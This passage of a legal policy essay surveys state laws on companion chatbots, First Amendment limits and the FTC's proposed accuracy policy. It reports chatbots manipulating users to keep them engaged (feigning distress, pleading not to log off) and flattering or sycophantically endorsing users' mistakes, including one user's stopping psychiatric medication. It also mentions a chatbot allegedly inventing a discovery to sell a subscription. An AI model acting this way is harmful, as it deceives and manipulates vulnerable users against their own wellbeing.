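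In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, people stayed longest when the chatbot mentioned having one more thing to say. The law's list does not name this technique. The seventh item might cover it, and a court could add it because the law introduces the list with "including". Pincus, in *HB 2225 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony, followup email, and thoughts on amendments*, told legislators that the list also omitted the most powerful technique, a chatbot calling itself "I". Banning that would have affected almost every chatbot on the market, including those that nobody uses for company.

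The list applies only when the operator knows that the user is a minor or when the chatbot is directed at minors, so it protects adults only if they use a children's product. In Washington, the operator of a companion app for adults must disclose that the chatbot is not human, but the chatbot can still plead with a lonely 50-year-old not to log off. If the chatbot says that it is lonely too, the user could argue that this contradicts the notice. The operator would answer that the notice does not cover feelings.

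A violation of HB 2225 automatically counts as an unfair or deceptive act under Washington's Consumer Protection Act. Users can therefore sue, but the law sets no minimum award, according to LexBlog. That makes small cases less attractive than in California, where a user with a minor injury can still claim $1,000.

The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) has a shorter list, which again protects only minors. An operator that knows or has reason to believe that a user is a minor must try to prevent its chatbot from feigning distress when the user wants to leave, and from giving rewards or affirmations meant to reinforce behavior or keep the user talking. "Reason to believe" covers more children than California's "knows", since an operator cannot ignore signs of a user's age, such as repeated mentions of ninth-grade homework. Injured users can sue for the greater of their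 actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The Washington and Oregon laws both take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mayer Brown (2026). Morgan Lewis (2026) advises companies not to assume that complying with SB 243 will satisfy either law.

### New York's ban on flattery and sycophancy

On October 28, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a second New York law, which goes much further than Article 47. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe" features, including any that "engage in flattery or sycophancy with the user". Others include outputs that:

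- suggest that the chatbot is human, alive or has human emotions;
- imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user;
- present something as its own opinion, or make an emotional appeal;
- encourage the user to keep conversations secret or not to seek professional help.

The law applies to almost any chatbot that gives ongoing, adaptive replies, so it probably covers ChatGPT as well as Replika. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and can ask a court to order the company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and the algorithms trained on it.

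Although the law's title refers to minors, it also protects adults whose ages the operator has not checked. An operator may provide these features only if it has checked the user's age by an approved method and does not know the user to be a minor. Ticking an "I am over 18" box is not enough. If the operator in the medication example had not checked the woman's age, its chatbot's warm approval could violate the New York law from January 2027. Once she proved she was an adult, the operator could let the chatbot flatter her again. Many companies may find it cheaper to check ages than to retrain a model that adults like.

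The law does not define sycophancy. If the word has the meaning researchers usually give it, the ban is partly a rule about accuracy, and examiners could measure violations. But a court might read "flattery or sycophancy" as a single idea and look only for excessive praise. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). A tutor that tells a child "good work" after a correct answer should be safe, but the law does not explicitly allow it. The attorney general can issue regulations, and defining sycophancy by measured error rates would remove much of the doubt.

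Some of the other bans could make it harder for a chatbot to volunteer an unwelcome truth. The law treats it as unsafe to use a person's health information that the chatbot acquired more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. Suppose a 16-year-old mentions on Monday that she has bipolar disorder, and on Thursday says that she has hardly slept and feels wonderful. A therapist would connect the two remarks, but a chatbot following this rule could not. It also could not say "I'm worried about you", because that suggests a human emotion. It could say that needing little sleep can be a sign of mania, but without the diagnosis it would have less reason to raise the subject.

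The legislature had reason to set these limits, since a chatbot that remembers what frightened a child last week can use it to keep her talking. A narrower rule could let a chatbot use old health information for a safety warning but not to prolong the conversation.

SB 243 uses a reasonable person standard, but under the New York law, the test is whether a feature's outputs could deceive minors, including "credulous and unthinking" ones, about the chatbot being a machine. A company therefore cannot defend a misleading chatbot by arguing that most teenagers would see through it.

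### Partial rules on accuracy in Oregon and Utah

None of these laws directly requires a chatbot's answers to be accurate. Oregon's comes fairly close for one kind of answer, because operators must try to prevent a chatbot from making a "material misrepresentation" to a minor about its identity, capabilities or training data, including when the minor asks. If a companion app told a teenager that it could judge whether it was safe for her to stop her medication, it would probably be misrepresenting its capabilities. The rule would be much harder to apply if she asked whether she was right to stop and the app said yes, because that answer would be about her illness, though it could cause the same harm.

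Utah mentions accuracy directly but makes the requirement optional. A company accused of breaking the state's professional licensing law, for example by offering therapy without a license, has a defense if it adopted, filed and followed a written safety policy. The policy must describe how the company:

- involves licensed therapists in developing and reviewing the chatbot;
- arranges regular, objective reviews of its safety, accuracy and effectiveness;
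- tests that it poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed therapist;
- puts users' mental health ahead of engagement and profit.

These standards are the most demanding in any of the laws, and they resemble a duty of care combined with a duty of loyalty. Companies would struggle to meet the comparison with a licensed therapist, because commercial therapy chatbots fell far short of human therapists in Moore and colleagues' tests. But a company that ignores the standards loses only the defense, which does not apply to negligence suits or other claims, so its incentive to comply depends on how much it fears a licensing case like Pennsylvania's.

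Utah also requires a form of conflict disclosure. If a mental health chatbot promotes a product during a conversation, it must label the message as an advertisement and disclose any sponsorship or business connection. The company may not use what a user has said to choose which products to advertise to her, but it may use it to decide when to advertise the chatbot itself. An operator could apparently wait until she sounded upset to offer her the premium plan, which is close to what the complaint against Replika describes. The state's consumer protection division can impose fines of up to $2,500 per violation.

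The table compares the main provisions. Its California entry describes SB 243 as the legislature passed it in 2025, before SB 1119 amended the section on notices.

| Law | Chatbots covered | Notice of AI status | Ban on claiming to be human | Ban on manipulative engagement | Rule on accuracy | Enforcement | Effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Able to meet social needs and sustain a relationship | If a reasonable person would be misled; always for known minors | None | None | None | Private suits; at least $1,000 per violation | January 2026 |
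| New York Article 47 | Remember users, ask unprompted emotional questions and discuss personal matters | At the start, then every three hours | None | None | None | Attorney general; up to $15,000 a day | November 2025 |
| New York S. 9051-B | Nearly all chatbots with ongoing, adaptive replies | None | Minors and users of unchecked age | Minors and users of unchecked age | None directly, but bans sycophancy toward the same users | Attorney general; up to $25,000 per violation | January 2027 |
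| Utah HB 452 | Resemble therapy and seem able to help with mental health | Before first use, after a week away and on request | Must disclose AI status if asked | None, but limits advertising | Reviews are a condition of an optional defense | State agency; up to $2,500 per violation | May 2025 |
| Washington HB 2225 | Humanlike and able to sustain a relationship | At the start, then every three hours; hourly for minors | All users | Minors | None | State and private suits; no minimum award | January 2027 |
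| Oregon SB 1546 | Remember users, ask unprompted emotional questions and discuss personal matters | If a reasonable person would be misled; always for minors | Minors | Minors | No misrepresenting the chatbot's own capabilities to minors | Private suits; at least $1,000 per violation | January 2027 |

### Whether reminders change anything

Legislatures have relied on AI notices more than on any other measure, but the evidence that these notices protect people is weak. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, an AI label did not make replies less influential, but the experiments tested one label on one reply, not the effect of seeing a notice every day for a year. Repetition might eventually help people absorb the message, or they might stop reading the notice, as they do with cookie warnings.

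Reminders also correct the belief that the chatbot is human, which Fraser and colleagues observe most users do not hold. The woman in the medication example could read "you are not communicating with a human" before every conversation and still think her companion gives good advice.

The three-hour interval also means that many users, including the average teenager on ChatGPT by OpenAI's figures, would never see a second notice. Pincus argued that a notice every three hours could not counter a chatbot that constantly speaks as if it were a person. During six and a half hours of continuous conversation, a user in New York would see three notices, at the start and after three and six hours, while a minor in Washington would see seven. The heaviest users therefore receive the most reminders, and they are likely to include many of the most attached users.

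Reminders that a chatbot is not human could harm some users. An interruption of this kind might take away the feeling of being heard, which De Freitas and colleagues link to reduced loneliness, and remind an isolated user that she has no one else to talk to. If the notice appeared while she was describing thoughts of self-harm, she might take it as a rejection. Neither New York's notice rule nor Washington's makes an exception for users in crisis.

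Cheng and colleagues' experiments were not designed to detect the harm this argument predicts, and that possible harm has to be weighed against the benefit to people who really are confused. A notice could have helped Wongbandue and might help someone whose delusions involve the chatbot. A trial could settle much of the disagreement by randomly assigning users to different notices and tracking their loneliness, hours of use and willingness to seek help. Until then, a sensible precaution would be to show the notice at the start of a conversation but, when a user is in distress, to show crisis information or a suggestion to call a particular friend first.

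The New York State Assembly's *A. 6767* (2025), an earlier bill for Article 47, would have required notices to state that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion", in bold capital letters of at least 16-point type. The version in force requires only a statement that the user is not communicating with a human. The longer notice would have exposed more emotional falsehoods, such as a chatbot's claim to miss its user, but it would also have been harsher for a lonely person to read every three hours.

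### China's draft rules on humanlike AI

In December 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities and interact with people emotionally. The draft would require providers to make clear that users are dealing with AI and to remind them to take a break after two hours of continuous use. Its deception rules go further than those of most American states because they protect adults as well as children. They would forbid false promises that seriously affect a user's behavior, and the use of misleading information or "emotional traps" to lead people into unreasonable decisions. The final wording may differ. A rule like the last one might apply if a chatbot had talked the woman into stopping her medication, but she had stopped before she asked.

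## Chiles v. Salazar and the constitutional limits on regulating what chatbots say

An American state that copied China's draft ban on misleading users would have to defend it under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict or compel speech. Operators could challenge the companion chatbot laws on the same ground. The most relevant precedent is *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), in which the U.S. Supreme Court treated a counselor's talk therapy as speech rather than medical conduct. The Trump administration is also trying to override state laws that would require AI companies to change their models' "truthful outputs".

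### A counselor who only talks

In 2019, Colorado banned licensed counselors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, a practice known as conversion therapy. Counselors who broke the ban risked a fine, probation or the loss of their license. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counselor in Colorado who prescribes no drugs and uses no physical methods, asked the courts only to stop the state from applying the law to her conversations with clients. Two lower courts refused, reasoning that the law regulated treatment and affected speech incidentally.

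On March 31, 2026, the Supreme Court reversed, 8–1. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the state could not turn Chiles's words into conduct by calling them a treatment. The law also discriminated by viewpoint, since it let her help a client accept being gay but not help one who wanted to change. The lower courts should therefore have applied strict scrutiny, a test few laws survive, which requires a state to prove that its restriction is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. The Court left the lower courts to apply that test but, according to SCOTUSblog, strongly hinted that the ban would fail.

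Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the only dissenter, argued that states have long regulated medical treatment and do not lose that power when the treatment consists of words. Gorsuch answered that psychiatrists once classed homosexuality as a mental disorder. He wrote that, under the dissent's logic, a state could probably have banned counselors from affirming gay clients at the time.

Colorado compared its ban with three older kinds of law that affect what professionals say. The Court found that none of them supported it:

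- Licensing laws traditionally set the qualifications for a profession, not the opinions its members may express.
- Informed consent laws require doctors to disclose facts about a physical procedure that would be an assault without the patient's agreement.
- Malpractice law makes professionals liable only if a breach of duty injured someone, whereas Colorado could punish Chiles without showing any injury.

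### Chatbots that give mental health advice

Pennsylvania's suit over "Emilie" is fairly safe under *Chiles* because it concerns the lack of a license and a false claim to have one, not an opinion about depression. Illinois's ban on AI therapy is less secure. The ban doesn't favor one approach to treatment over another, but a company whose chatbot only talks could argue, as Chiles did, that the state is restricting speech.

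A state would take a bigger risk if it dictated what advice chatbots may give. Suppose a law forbade them to encourage anyone to stop psychiatric medication but let them encourage people to stay on it. Most clinicians might approve of this law, but it would permit only one of two opposing views, and some people sincerely object to these drugs. Gorsuch wrote that the prevailing standard of care "cannot mark the outer boundary" of what professionals may say in the future.

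A law requiring chatbots to mention the risk of relapse would not ban any opinion, but the state could not easily defend it as an informed consent law. In *Canterbury*, the surgeon had to disclose the risks of an operation he was about to perform. A companion app performs no procedure and prescribes nothing, so the state would need another reason for making its operator give the warning.

*Chiles* leaves more room for private lawsuits. The woman in the medication example would have to prove that the operator's carelessness caused her relapse, which is the hardest part of her case. But the Court said that strict requirements of proof may give speech enough "breathing room", so having to meet that burden would help her answer a First Amendment defense. A regulator trying to punish the reply without proving an injury would find that defense harder to overcome.

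Justice Elena Kagan agreed with the result but suggested that some rules on health advice might face a less demanding test. She wrote that a law that regulates a subject without favoring a viewpoint would raise "a different and more difficult question". A requirement to test every mental health chatbot before release, whatever its approach to treatment, might be such a law. But only Justice Sonia Sotomayor joined Kagan's opinion, and Kagan left the question for another case.

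### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

Nobody doubted that Chiles was speaking, but it is less clear who speaks when a model generates a reply that no person has written or read. In *Garcia*, Character Technologies argued in 2025 that the First Amendment barred the mother's claims because users have a right to receive what its characters say. Judge Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' rights, but she was not prepared at that stage to hold that the output was speech. The company had compared its characters with films and video games without explaining why "words strung together by an LLM" deserved the same protection. The case settled before she returned to the question.

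In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media, Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that a platform might have a weaker claim to First Amendment protection if it left decisions about content to an AI system instead of making them itself.

In comments to the FTC, the digital rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) argue for constitutional protection of chatbot output. They say developers express themselves when they choose what a model learns from, which replies to reward and how it should behave. They rely on *Moody*, in which the Court held that platforms express themselves when they select and arrange other people's posts. They also point out that courts have protected search results and video games, whose output changes with what the player does. The ACLU (2026) argues that only some uses of AI involve protected speech.

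An operator accused of sycophancy would have trouble arguing that the flattery is its own expression because it reflects its developers' choices. The operator would have to say that it chose to make the model flatter people, which would help a plaintiff prove that it knew about the problem. OpenAI could hardly say this about the GPT-4o update, which it withdrew as a mistake. The argument from users' rights avoids this difficulty, because a user can have an interest in receiving a reply even if nobody at the company meant to say it.

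If courts held that chatbot output was not speech, a state could set accuracy standards for it much as it sets standards for brakes. But the state could also forbid chatbots to criticize the governor. For that reason, appeals courts are unlikely to leave all chatbot output unprotected, and a legislature would be unwise to assume they will.

### Four precedents on disclosure and falsehood

If the First Amendment protects chatbot output, a duty of candor would have to be consistent with several older decisions. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled against two requirements that California had imposed on crisis pregnancy centers, which generally oppose abortion. Licensed centers had to tell clients about state-funded services that included abortion, and unlicensed centers had to disclose that they were unlicensed. The Court refused to treat "professional speech" as a separate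 category with less protection.

The notice for unlicensed centers was true and fairly short, but California had not shown that clients were confused, and some centers would have had to print it in many languages. An operator could make a similar objection to New York's AI notices, since most users already know they are talking to software. California's SB 243 is easier to defend, because operators must notify adults only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled.

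In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a lawyer advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, but didn't mention that they might still owe court costs. The Court let Ohio require him to disclose this. Under *Zauderer*, the government can generally require businesses to disclose "factual, noncontroversial information" in commercial speech without facing strict scrutiny, as long as the requirement is justified and not too burdensome.

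An operator that advertises its app as "always on your side" while knowing that the model endorses emotional users' mistakes resembles that lawyer. A state could more safely require the operator to publish the measured error rates than to call its product manipulative, because the company may dispute that judgment. Requiring a statement that the software cannot feel love is also riskier than requiring a statement that it is software, because people disagree about what AI systems can feel.

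In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), a man had falsely claimed to hold the Medal of Honor, and the Court struck down the law that made this a crime. A majority of the justices rejected the government's argument that false statements in general deserve no protection. States can still punish fraud. If a chatbot invents a discovery to sell a subscription, as ChatGPT allegedly did with Allan Brooks, a state can probably punish the company for fraud if it knew what its model was doing. A companion chatbot's false claim to have had a childhood dog is much closer to Alvarez's lie, so the First Amendment is more likely to protect it.

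Under *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980), commercial speech such as advertising has less protection than other speech, and misleading commercial speech has none. This is why the FTC can pursue companies for deceptive claims. But commercial speech mainly means speech that proposes a sale. A novel or newspaper article is not commercial speech just because people pay to read it, so the reply about bipolar medication probably isn't either, even though the woman pays for the app.

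These decisions would probably affect the four possible rules as follows:

| Precedent | Disclosing AI status | Disclosing conflicts of interest | Avoiding known falsehoods | Being accurate in every answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *NIFLA* | Allowed if users might be confused and the notice is brief | Allowed if limited to facts about the service | Allowed only if the rule targets fraud or a similar established wrong | Not allowed |
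| *Zauderer* | Allowed | Allowed if the facts are measurable and undisputed | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| *Alvarez* | Does not apply | Does not apply | Allowed for fraud, but not for every lie | Not allowed |
| *Central Hudson* | Allowed if silence would mislead buyers | Allowed if an advertisement would otherwise mislead | Allowed in advertisements and sales messages | Allowed only in advertisements and sales messages |

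A general duty of accuracy would have to pass strict scrutiny, and a rule covering every answer on every subject could hardly be narrowly tailored. Public Knowledge and the other groups add that accuracy makes little sense as a standard for a whole language model, although individual facts can be right or wrong.

A limit on sycophancy would be easier to defend. An examiner could add a user's opinion to questions and count how often a model changes its answer, without deciding which answer is true. The rule would depend on content, because the examiner would have to read the replies, but it would favor no viewpoint, so Kagan's reasoning might support it. The questions would have to be written carefully, since a model should change its answer when a user supplies relevant new facts.

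### Lawsuits against related state laws

Technology companies are already challenging similar requirements. On November 13, 2026, the trade group NetChoice sued New York over a law that will require social media platforms to display mental health warnings. The group objects that the state wrote the messages and is forcing private websites to deliver them (Foster, 2026, *NetChoice Sues New York*). A court has already blocked a similar law in Colorado (Law360, *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*).

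The case could affect chatbot laws. A notice that a chatbot is software is still easier to defend than a warning that a product may damage users' mental health, because anyone can confirm the notice but researchers still disagree about the harm. California's required statement that companion chatbots may be unsuitable for some minors falls between the two.

In July 2026, xAI challenged a Minnesota law against AI tools that make fake nude images of people. Mike Masnick of Techdirt condemned the tools but thought the law was so badly drafted that it was clearly unconstitutional. New York's ban on "flattery or sycophancy" has a comparable weakness because it doesn't define those terms. A company that is unsure what the ban covers may stop its chatbot from praising children at all.

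### The executive order on state AI laws

Federal law can preempt, or override, a conflicting state law even if the state law satisfies the First Amendment. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, that opposes state regulation of AI. It told the FTC to explain when federal law preempts state laws "that require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models".

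The order also told the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The Commerce Department had to list "onerous" state laws for the task force to consider, including any that require companies to alter truthful outputs or make unconstitutional disclosures. A candor law that required operators to publish test results could be listed if officials thought the disclosures violated the First Amendment.

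The president cannot preempt state laws by executive order alone. Congress can, but had declined to before he signed the order. McGuireWoods Consulting's *Executive Order Targets State AI Regulation Through Federal Preemption* (2026) reports that Senator Ted Cruz proposed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, which the Senate rejected almost unanimously in July 2025. Congress then left similar language out of the annual defense bill.

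The order asked White House advisers to draft legislation preempting conflicting state laws, but Mondaq explains that it told them not to propose preempting laws on children's safety. That exception would help the parts of the chatbot laws that protect minors. It applies only to the proposed legislation, so it does not stop the FTC or the Justice Department from objecting to those laws on other grounds.

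### The FTC's theory of hidden objectives

The FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on its proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), published on July 7, 2026. In it, the FTC assumes that AI companies have led customers to expect accurate and objective answers. According to Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, the FTC argues that a company may deceive those customers if it deliberately steers its model toward a different goal without telling them. Hallucinations generally do not count as deception, because they result from the technology's limits. A company can also avoid liability by disclosing the goal clearly, but not in fine print.

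The FTC's main example is Colorado's AI law, which can make companies liable for discriminatory results. The agency fears that companies will distort their models' answers to avoid being sued. In a passage that Reed Smith quotes, it says a state law requiring a company to deceive its customers "obviously conflicts" with the federal ban on deception. Comments closed on July 31, and the FTC does not appear to have issued a final version by early December.

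The proposal has critics with very different politics. In *Public Comment re*, the Cato Institute objects that the FTC would have to make subjective judgments about which output is "the best possible". The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other civil rights groups asked the agency to withdraw the statement. Public Knowledge and its co-authors compare the proposal to a federal agency telling newspapers to change their editorial practices or print a disclaimer. They also note that the White House's own March 2026 policy framework would let Americans seek redress when federal agencies try to dictate what AI systems say.

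The preemption argument looks weak. TechFreedom (2026), a think tank, wrote to the FTC that the agency's statute does not expressly preempt any state law, and that state consumer laws remain valid as long as they can coexist with it. Sayyed (2026), in a comment on TechFreedom's website, adds that a policy statement cannot preempt state law because it is not binding. The FTC would first have to adopt a formal rule, which takes much longer. Sayyed also criticizes the agency for never defining "accuracy" and for assuming, without evidence, what consumers expect.

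### Candor and "truthful outputs"

The FTC's theory was written with political bias in mind, but it fits sycophancy fairly well. An operator that rewards its model for keeping people subscribed has an objective that most users don't know about, and that objective makes the model's answers less accurate. Inside Privacy's summary refers to "undisclosed ideological or other objectives", so a commercial objective could qualify. The exemption for hallucinations would not clearly apply, because Pandey's experiments suggest that models often detect the user's mistake and agree anyway.

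An operator would have two good replies. The first is that the theory covers deliberate steering, and a company may make its model sycophantic by accident, as OpenAI says it did. That defense would weaken once the company had seen the test results and kept the model. The second is that people expect comfort from a companion app. This argument is more persuasive when a user wants sympathy after a bad day than when she asks whether it was right to stop her medication.

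Even if the FTC won, its theory would require operators to disclose how they trained the model, but not to make it accurate. An operator could keep the agreeable model as long as it told users plainly what it had trained the model to do. The SEC treats conflicts of interest similarly, but it also requires that the advice serve the client.

State candor rules mostly fit this policy. Requiring an operator to publish its sycophancy test results does not alter any output. A limit on sycophancy would mainly alter false outputs, and it would not require anyone to deceive a customer. To protect such a law, a state could specify that nothing in it requires a chatbot to withhold or change a true statement.

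New York could not easily add that sentence to its ban on unsafe features for minors, because the ban stops a chatbot from using health information from an earlier session, even to give a true warning. The federal government could argue that the ban suppresses truthful output, and New York would reply that it protects children's privacy and prevents manipulation.

The administration would have trouble attacking a state's candor law on free-speech grounds while defending its own proposal. TechFreedom argues that the FTC has not explained how the First Amendment lets it use deception law against AI outputs. If courts accept that objection, it will also weaken state laws that regulate the accuracy of replies. Disclosure rules are in a stronger position, and Public Knowledge and its co-authors say some transparency measures would be more likely to survive than the FTC's statement.
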